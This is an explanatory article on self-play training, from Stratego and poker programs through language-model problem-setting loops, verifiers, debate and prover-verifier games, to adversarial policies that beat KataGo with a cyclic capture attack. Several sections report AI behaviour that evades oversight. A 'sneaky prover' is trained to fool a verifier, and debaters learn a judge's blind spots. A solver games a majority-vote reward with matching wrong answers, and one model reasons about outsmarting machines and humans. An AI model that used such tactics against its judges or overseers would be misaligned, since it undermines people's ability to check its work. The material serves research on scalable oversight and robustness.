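Averaging the scores gives each move a value q(a). Playing the move with the highest average would make the program predictable and would rely too heavily on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The search instead makes one more damped update, for the current decision only. With p(a) as the network's probability for a move and m(a) as the magnet's, the settings used in the match give

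new p(a) is proportional to exp[(q(a) + 0.02 ln p(a) + 0.002 ln m(a)) / 0.022]

The program then draws its move from the new probabilities. If the network and the magnet both give two moves equal probability, a lead of 0.01 in value, on a scale from −1 to +1, raises the better move's probability to 61%, and a lead of 0.05 raises it to 91%. The program therefore still chooses randomly between moves of nearly equal value but rarely plays a much worse one.

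Sokota and colleagues measured what each part adds:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

Full search adds 123 points, which gives an expected score of about 67% against the network without search. The learned beliefs account for 70 of those points, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Without the penalty for leaving the network's policy, the program played far worse with search than without it, because search fitted its moves to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

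### Fifteen wins against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself over a week on 16 H100 chips. Training, including the belief network, cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash author's memory of how long the training ran. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games, so faster hardware and code explain only part of the difference in cost.

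In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world and 15 Dutch championships. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win.

The match was also a partial test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that De Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. But one person's search over 20 games is a weak substitute for a best response. The FightLadder exploiters, by contrast, could practice against a frozen agent throughout their training.

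At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Players found its pieces hard to identify. It used some bluffs less often than humans do, used others that humans consider too risky, and arranged its starting pieces less predictably. It surrounded its flag with bombs about two thirds of the time, so opponents could not be sure in any game whether it had done so.

The same techniques beat top players at Barrage Stratego, a faster form of the game with eight pieces a side. Niemeijer lost to the network without search by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. He then lost to the network with search by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though both used the same arrangements and he had already had 50 games to study them.

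Ataraxos is one of several recent results that favor general learning methods for games with hidden information. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports that researchers had long assumed algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat policy-gradient methods in such games, and describes a study that challenges this assumption. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play on a strategy game with a hidden map. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Even here, a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. The match results show that the agent is strong against people, but it could still be highly exploitable.

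### Safe play and profitable play

A strategy that is hard to exploit may win very little from a bad opponent. In the betting game, the equilibrium bluffer averages 1/3 of a chip whether the second player always folds, always calls or mixes the two. Bluffing every time earns 1 chip against someone who always folds, but the average drops to 0 if the opponent notices and starts calling.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to collect these extra winnings. The program uses a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and it trained against weak players the researchers had written by hand and a league of its own past versions. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from the weak players it had trained against, compared with about 0.5 for a program trained only in a league.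 In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. The gains in Leduc carried over to weak players the program had not trained against.

Those weak players never changed their strategy. A cleverer opponent could pretend to fold too often, wait for the program to start bluffing, and then call. Murgoci and colleagues report that the program lost nothing against equilibrium opponents, but that is a poor test of safety because an exploitable strategy can pass it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock loses nothing on average against an opponent who chooses each move equally often, but it loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1.

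## What replaces the rules when the task is not a game?

In chess, the rules determine who won, easily and without mistakes. No such rules determine whether a legal argument is sound, and a program that runs can still do the wrong thing. Researchers who want language models to learn by self-play therefore need another way to decide the winner. Some train the models on games and test whether the practice helps with other tasks. Others use a computer program to check the answers, or a judge to assess them.

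### Playing text games to get better at mathematics

A language model can play a game by reading the position as text and writing its move. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. One model plays both sides. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and its only reward is the result of the game. As in AlphaGo's self-play, training makes the winner's choices more likely and the loser's less likely, but here those choices include the written reasoning.

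Training has to correct for any advantage that comes from a player's seat. In tic-tac-toe, the first player has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL keeps a running average b of the results for each seat in each game, and trains on R − b, where R is the latest result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). If first players average +0.3 and second players average −0.3, a win counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second, while a loss counts as −1.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

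For comparison, other copies of each model learned by imitating 25,000 game records from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on the eight tests, in percent:

| Model | Before | Imitating game records | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
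| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model. But the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained at least 8 points, while the two models with further training gained at most 2. Much of the gain may therefore be a habit of careful reasoning that models can also learn from other kinds of training. Results on a dice game called Pig also suggest that the gain may not be specific to self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before training, and at least 97.6% after training on any one of the three games. A model can't learn about dice from tic-tac-toe, so it had probably just learned to give its move in the required form.

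The opponent did matter. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores leveled off. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% and the reasoning scores rose for longer.

Some reasoning habits carried over from games to mathematics better than others. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in game records and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, splitting a problem into cases appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because few of the mathematics problems call for them.

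### How much of the gain needs games?

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with other training material. The researchers first had a language model invent 26 games. It could write the rules but couldn't change the code that assigns the reward. A second model, from a different family, then programmed each game from the same description without seeing the first version. If the two versions gave different outcomes, the system rejected the game. With SPIRAL's three games and many changes of rules, board size and notation, this produced 336 variants.

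Training had two stages. The model first imitated games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, and then it played against itself. As a control, another copy imitated the same teacher's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems, with the same amount of text. These are the averages on 13 tests:

| Model | Before | Imitating non-game solutions | Imitating games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
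| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points and self-play for 2.4. Games were somewhat better training material than ordinary problems for three models, and clearly worse for Mistral-Nemo. The copy that had learned from ordinary problems got no second stage of practice, so we can't tell whether self-play adds more than further training on problems with known answers would.

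The reasoning in the records was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, far below its starting point. A wider variety of games helped more than a larger number of records. With the number of recorded games fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5, and with all 29 families, about 1,000 records were enough.

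Imitating the games raised scores by 28.5 points on logical deduction, 18.9 on spatial tasks and tracking, 13.2 on mathematics, and only 6.7 on tests of knowledge. That order makes sense, since the result of a card game can reward careful deduction but doesn't provide facts about subjects such as chemistry.

A language model can also learn from games played by other programs. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained MuZero-style programs on board games and turned the programs' searches into text that describes the chosen move, a plausible alternative and the likely reply. Software replayed every line on the board and discarded records it couldn't reproduce. Training on this text raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6, though the size of the gain depended on the model.

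### One round of Absolute Zero

In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can check many answers directly. The learner still needs a supply of problems, and in problem-setting loops it writes its own. One role, the proposer, sets problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model plays both roles, and a round goes like this:

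1. **Propose.** The model sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a Python program and an input. Suppose the program keeps the even numbers in a list, squares them and adds them up, and the input is [3, 4, 7, 2].
2. **Check the problem.** Python runs the program twice. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different results. Here both runs give 20, which becomes the correct answer.
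3. **Solve.** The model now gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output by reasoning. Suppose two of its eight attempts give 20.
4. **Reward the solver.** A correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and one in the wrong format −1.
5. **Reward the proposer.** If s is the share of correct attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. Here s is 0.25, so it earns 0.75.
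6. **Update.** Training adjusts the model's weights using both sets of rewards. It compares each reward only with others for the same role and type of problem.

In other rounds the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits given examples. The process started from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer can set a problem without having the answer, because running the program produces it. The model can therefore set problems that it usually gets wrong.

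Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practiced only on code. The best earlier model of that size trained by reinforcement learning averaged 48.6, after training on 57,000 human-selected problems. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

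### Paying for problems of middling difficulty

A problem that the solver always gets right, or always gets wrong, gives it little to learn from. Many of these systems score several attempts at the same problem and train on how each attempt's reward differs from the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to train on. With a success rate of p and G attempts, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of this as

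p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1, and 92% when p is 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues say they want to reward moderate difficulty, but their formula pays the most for a problem that the solver gets right only once. Explorer-Zero instead pays 1 − |2s − 1|, which is highest at a solve rate of one half (it adds small bonuses for other qualities). For eight attempts, the two formulas give:

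| Correct attempts | Absolute Zero | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Chance reduces the difference, because a very hard problem usually goes unsolved and then gives the Absolute Zero proposer no reward. If the solver makes n attempts and succeeds on each with probability p, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak moves down to about 0.06, so measuring the solve rate more accurately would push the proposer towards harder problems.

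Neither formula measures whether practice on a problem improves the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − s as a common reward and proposes instead rewarding the proposer for where a problem moves the solver.

### Problems that stop teaching

Training the proposer made only a small difference, despite the care taken over its reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average fell 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems.

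They also tried to make problems harder by requiring new programs to build on old ones. The model often wrote a program that only returned the old program's result, so the problem was no harder than before. Bonuses for complicated or unusual programs made no clear difference.

Questions can also seem more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes questions that look different but need nearly identical reasoning, and proposers that cycle through the same kinds of question across rounds, as the rock-paper-scissors learner cycles through its three signs.

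Theorem proving has the same trouble, even though proof checkers such as Lean are about as reliable as a referee can be, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a pointless theorem. Problem-setters tend to produce theorems that are artificially complicated and not fundamental, a problem Chen and Li (2026) address in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) therefore adds a third role, a guide that scores each problem's quality. It also reports two ways the loop can stall. If the problem-setter stops learning, the solver soon exhausts its problems. If the solver's attempts become too alike, the problem-setter loses its training signal, presumably because the attempts at a problem then tend to succeed or fail together.

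*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer write a complete interactive environment, such as a deduction game or a set of simulated tools, along with the code that scores it and a hint that must not give away the answer. Part of the proposer's reward is how much the hint raises the solver's average score. A large increase suggests that the task is possible but that the solver can't yet do it unaided. In one environment, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1. The rest of the reward favors environments in which the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time without the hint.

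This raised a 30-billion-weight model's average score on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for training on a fixed collection of environments built by hand. But the loop depended on outside documents, since the proposer normally reads a new one from a large collection before it writes an environment. Without them, it produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the model's best average was 53.5. In another run, the proposer had the documents but got no training and no memory of earlier environments. The model then scored 40.5, nearly 10 points lower than before any training. Because that run removed both the proposer's training and its memory, it doesn't show which change lowered the score.

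The hint fails as a safeguard if an environment's scoring code rewards an arbitrary answer and the hint points towards that answer. The solver would do badly without the hint and well with it, so the proposer would earn a high reward for a broken task. The checks on SPADE's games wouldn't catch this, because they only test whether the code is valid and runs.

Explorer-Zero instead shows that a task is possible by having its proposer carry it out first, for instance in a simulated set of phone apps, and saving the resulting state. The solver starts where the proposer started and succeeds if it reaches a matching state. It earns partial credit for reaching states saved along the way, so failed attempts can still differ in reward. A 30-billion-weight model trained this way completed 59.67% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of using such apps, compared with 62.65% after training on human-written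 tasks. However, the proposer also writes the task description that the solver reads. A filter checks that the proposer came across every app and object named in the description, but not that the description matches what the proposer did.

### What a checker can miss

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on a few inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A program meant to sort lists could pass three such tests by storing the three answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests with Verus, a tool that checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input.

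In their loop, the solver attempts each problem ten times, and the system labels the problem easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the share of attempts that Verus accepts. The proposer, which gets no reward, then sees labeled examples and writes new problems of each kind. The solver trains only on accepted solutions.

On one set of Rust programming problems, the trained model solved 65.6% on the first attempt, compared with 34.5% when it practiced only on the original problems. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its solutions, right or wrong, the figure fell to 31.8%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 60.2%. The proposer had only loose control over difficulty, since the solver passed 55% of attempts at the problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

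Verus can reject a correct program, but it doesn't accept one that breaks its specification. It can't check whether the specification itself is correct. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

The check on the problems can matter as much as the check on the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like Absolute Zero's with and without the rule that a program must run and give the same output twice. The model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 14% to 71% with the rule and fell to 0.2% without it, even though Python still graded the answers. Without the rule, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects, so matching Python's answer was a poor test of the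 solver's reasoning.

Removing the rule didn't cause this collapse in a small artificial language where every program has one definite output. Python needs the filter because it allows ambiguous programs.

Checkers like these also evaluate only the answer. During Absolute Zero's training, a Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues flagged this as a safety concern, but nothing in the reward discouraged such reasoning.

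### Debate, where winning means persuading a judge

Many questions have no checker. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest for such questions in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so self-play applies directly. The researchers hoped that a debater would find it easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

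Debate rewards honesty only if the judge sides with the truthful debater more than half the time. Suppose both debaters know the right answer and each chooses which side to argue. If they choose the same side, each has an even chance of winning. If they choose different sides, the truthful debater wins with probability w. Whatever the opponent does, arguing for the truth is the better choice when w is above one half, and lying is better when w is below one half. Lowering the judge's accuracy from 51% to 49% therefore changes the result of training from two honest debaters to two liars.

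The value of w also varies by topic. A judge who is right about most questions may still have a blind spot, such as trusting confident statistics too readily, and training will teach the debaters to lie about the topics where that blind spot applies. The honest side can also be harder to argue. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find in the time available. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

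Experiments in 2024 gave debate qualified support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Model judges chose the right one of two answers 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. The judges became more accurate when the debaters picked their most persuasive arguments.

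Reading comprehension favors debate, because the debaters can quote evidence that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer it has been given, whether or not it is correct. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was sometimes no better than letting the judge answer alone.

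In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win, which neither of those studies did. They again used questions about stories. Judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate after the training. Training a single consultant to persuade brought no such improvement, which suggests that the benefit came from having an opponent. But the training was short and the gains were small, and longer training would have given the debaters more opportunity to exploit the judge's blind spots.

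### Prover and verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a related contest in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first found that the ordinary method of rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check.

In a prover-verifier game, a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and a stronger prover plays two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and the sneaky prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a wrong one. In each new round, the verifier is retrained on the solutions that fooled it, and the provers then have to adapt.

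The verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which were now explained more clearly, but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which were now more convincing. The training also relied on problems whose answers were already known. For other problems, someone has to decide which prover was the sneaky one.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

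Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) addressed obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their method, one side breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each of those is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Whether real arguments are stable is an open question.

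In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They estimated that an overseer 400 Elo points weaker than the system it oversees would succeed 51.7% of the time at debate, but less than 14% of the time in their three other contests.

By 2026, judges had also entered problem-setting loops. Molfetta and colleagues cite one called SCOPE, in which a judge model grades open-ended answers against written criteria. (The attack games used to harden language models need a judge too, to decide whether a reply was harmful.)

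Pu and colleagues tested a particularly weak judge, the solver's own majority answer. The solver answers each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 16 that agree with it. Sixteen identical answers get the maximum reward, whether they are right or wrong. When the system filtered out ambiguous programs, the solver reached 67% accuracy, surprisingly close to the 71% it reached when Python graded the answers. Without the filter, the solver learned to give matching answers regardless of whether they were correct, and within about 200 steps its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero.

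Letting 5% of the bad programs through the filter was enough to start the process. The average gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems still looked normal.

A learner can become only as reliable as whatever decides the winner, whether that is a game's rules, an automatic checker or a judge. Poker results can't correct a model's mistakes in chemistry, a proof checker can't fix a careless specification, and a debater trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's mistakes too. The reward doesn't reveal these errors because it comes from the same source as they do, so finding them requires a separate test that the learner hasn't trained against.

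## How can a weak opponent beat a superhuman program?

Self-play teaches a program to beat opponents much like itself. An opponent trained only to beat that program can find very different ways to win, and it may not need to play well. Researchers call the strategy it learns an adversarial policy. The opponent is the adversary, and the program under attack is the victim.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this with simulated humanoid robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks or run past a blocker. The victims had learned by self-play over at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the adversary only for winning.

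In the running game, an ordinary self-taught blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. The adversary stopped the runner 86% of the time. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by feeding it a typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. The table shows how often the runner won:

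| | Against the ordinary blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Runner can't see the blocker | 22% | 99% |

So the adversary did almost no blocking and won because of what the runner saw. Odd behavior alone wasn't enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. The attack didn't always work. In wrestling, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

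The victims in these experiments weren't very good, so a program far above human level might not fail in the same way. Nobody had shown that these simulated robots matched a human at anything, and a simulated runner can fall over after a small error.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the same idea on KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they couldn't see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has that much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

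The adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The search also had to change. AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead sampled a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. This predicts how KataGo would play if it did not look ahead. Running KataGo's full search at each of those turns would have been more accurate, but it would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits in each KataGo search.

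The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold (50% at first, later 75%), it moved on to a stronger version. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's network used about 2% as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

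### An early win by passing

The first successful adversary exploited how a Go game ends. Play stops when both players pass in succession. Under the computer rules used in these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color, apart from stones that provably can't survive.

The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed instead. The adversary also passed, ending the game. KataGo's large empty areas counted for neither player because they touched the stray stones, so the adversary won with its corner. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

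*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness. Two people finishing such a game would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them, and give KataGo the win. On this view, KataGo had played sensibly and lost on a technicality.

But KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others, and its network receives the rules as part of its input. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make it play more like people. Its forecasts show that it misjudged the position. In a sample of 250 games, the network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move and predicted a lead of about 135 points on average. KataGo then passed and lost 247 of those games.

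The objection is partly right about how much the attack matters. With 32 or more visits, KataGo looked far enough ahead to avoid the trap. A simple patch that forbade passing while it could still affect the result also stopped the adversary completely. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the patch and trained a new adversary from scratch. It wins by capturing a large group of stones, which would also decide the game under human scoring.

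### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of the board, and the stones never move. Stones of the same color that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, and two touching stones there have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

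A player can protect a group by enclosing empty points, called eyes. The opponent usually can't play inside a one-point eye, because the new stone would have no liberties. If that point is the group's last liberty, however, the move is allowed and captures the group. A group with two separate eyes can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The cyclic attack goes like this:

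1. The adversary places a small group in one part of the board, where it looks weak.
2. KataGo surrounds the group. Its surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

In one game the researchers analyzed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. More than a hundred moves later, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find. It didn't play that move, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring.

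The margins are large because so much depends on one capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists ten sample games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, most of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### Win rates, even with ten million visits

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
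|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits, so at 4,096 it is well above human level. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attack played only 50 games at ten million visits, so its true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even 58% would be remarkable. The attack also won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched version, so it didn't rely on a side effect of the patch.

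The adversary is a weak Go player, even though training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go novice, won both games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers then put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage there because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than a human's, but the researchers doubt that predicting human moves better would have helped much.

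KataGo beats top professionals, who beat novices, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though Go players can usually be ranked by strength. According to work from 2020, such cycles become rarer in real games as players get better. That may hold for players who are all trying to play Go well, but the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo.

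A DeepMind team, Timbers and colleagues, independently found a similar result. Their adversary won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could only estimate that copy's strength, and their estimates range from a top-300 human player to slightly better than any human.

### Other programs, and a person without a computer

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs to test whether the attack worked only because of an accident in one network's training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still searching as if its opponent were KataGo.

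Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, did much better. He studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo program run by someone outside the team and then the top-ranked program on its server. He also won after giving it three, five and then nine extra stones at the start. A professional with nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

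Pelrine's wins show that the attack is a general plan and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network. Other players have since used it against more programs, including Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Finding the attack took more than 2,000 GPU-days, but an ordinary strong player can carry it out.

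### Does self-play visit such positions too rarely?

A full explanation has to cover why training left the mistake in place, why the mistake concerns rings, and why search doesn't catch it. A plausible reason training left it in place is that large rings in danger hardly ever occur in normal Go. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says they are also very rare in its training games (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*).

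Self-play may also have kept the network from correcting the mistake. If the network rates a ring as safe, the side that owns it doesn't defend it, and the other side, which uses the same network, rarely attacks it. The ring then survives in most games, so the results appear to support the network's forecast.

The adversary's network provides some evidence for this explanation. It is a much smaller network of the same general kind, but it trained on these positions constantly. In games it won, its forecasts changed slowly and were less confident than KataGo's, which stayed wrong until shortly before the capture. Wu also reports that after training on added examples, KataGo judges the vast majority of ring positions correctly, though it still fails on some.

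But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a network may handle many unfamiliar positions well. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against several simple, very strange strategies, such as playing at random, filling the edge of the board in a spiral, or mirroring every move. None of them worked well once KataGo had even four visits. Something about rings must make the network extrapolate wrongly.

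### Does the network judge groups by a local rule?

KataGo's network consists mostly of convolutional layers, which compute the values at each point on the board from the values at nearby points in the previous layer. Information about a long group of stones therefore needs many layers to get from one end of the group to the other.

Suppose the network counts liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding new liberties at each one. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a closed ring the total can return to where it started, and later layers can add the same liberties again. The network might then count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

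In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on a Go forum, KataGo's developer says that the program's mistakes fit this idea. KataGo rates ring-shaped groups as more alive than they are, as it would if it counted their liberties, or an eye, more than once. The mistake appears only when the group surrounding the enemy stones links back to itself.

Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the color of a single stone broke the ring but didn't affect any group's liberties or prospects, or the best next moves, and changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The researchers compared the network's internal activity on such pairs and found the clearest differences in two or three channels of its 26th layer, where a channel is a set of numbers with one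 value for each point on the board. The same channels had changed most in a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

This is strong evidence that the closed ring triggers the mistake. The evidence for double counting is weaker, because nobody has traced such a count through the network, and the researchers caution that what they found in the 26th layer may be an effect of the problem and not its source. Wu says people still aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He also mentions another rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players often judge whether an eye is real by checking who controls the four points diagonal to it, but a ring can live with eyes that fail this test. That rule alone would make a ring look weaker than it is, so it doesn't explain why KataGo overestimated how safe these rings were.

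Convolutional layers can't be the only cause either, since a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead also lost to the attack.

### Why doesn't the search catch the mistake?

Looking ahead doesn't easily expose this mistake, because nearly every position in the search still contains the ring, and the network misjudges each one. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often predicted a loss only one move before the capture. If almost every move appears to win, the search has little basis for choosing the one that saves the ring.

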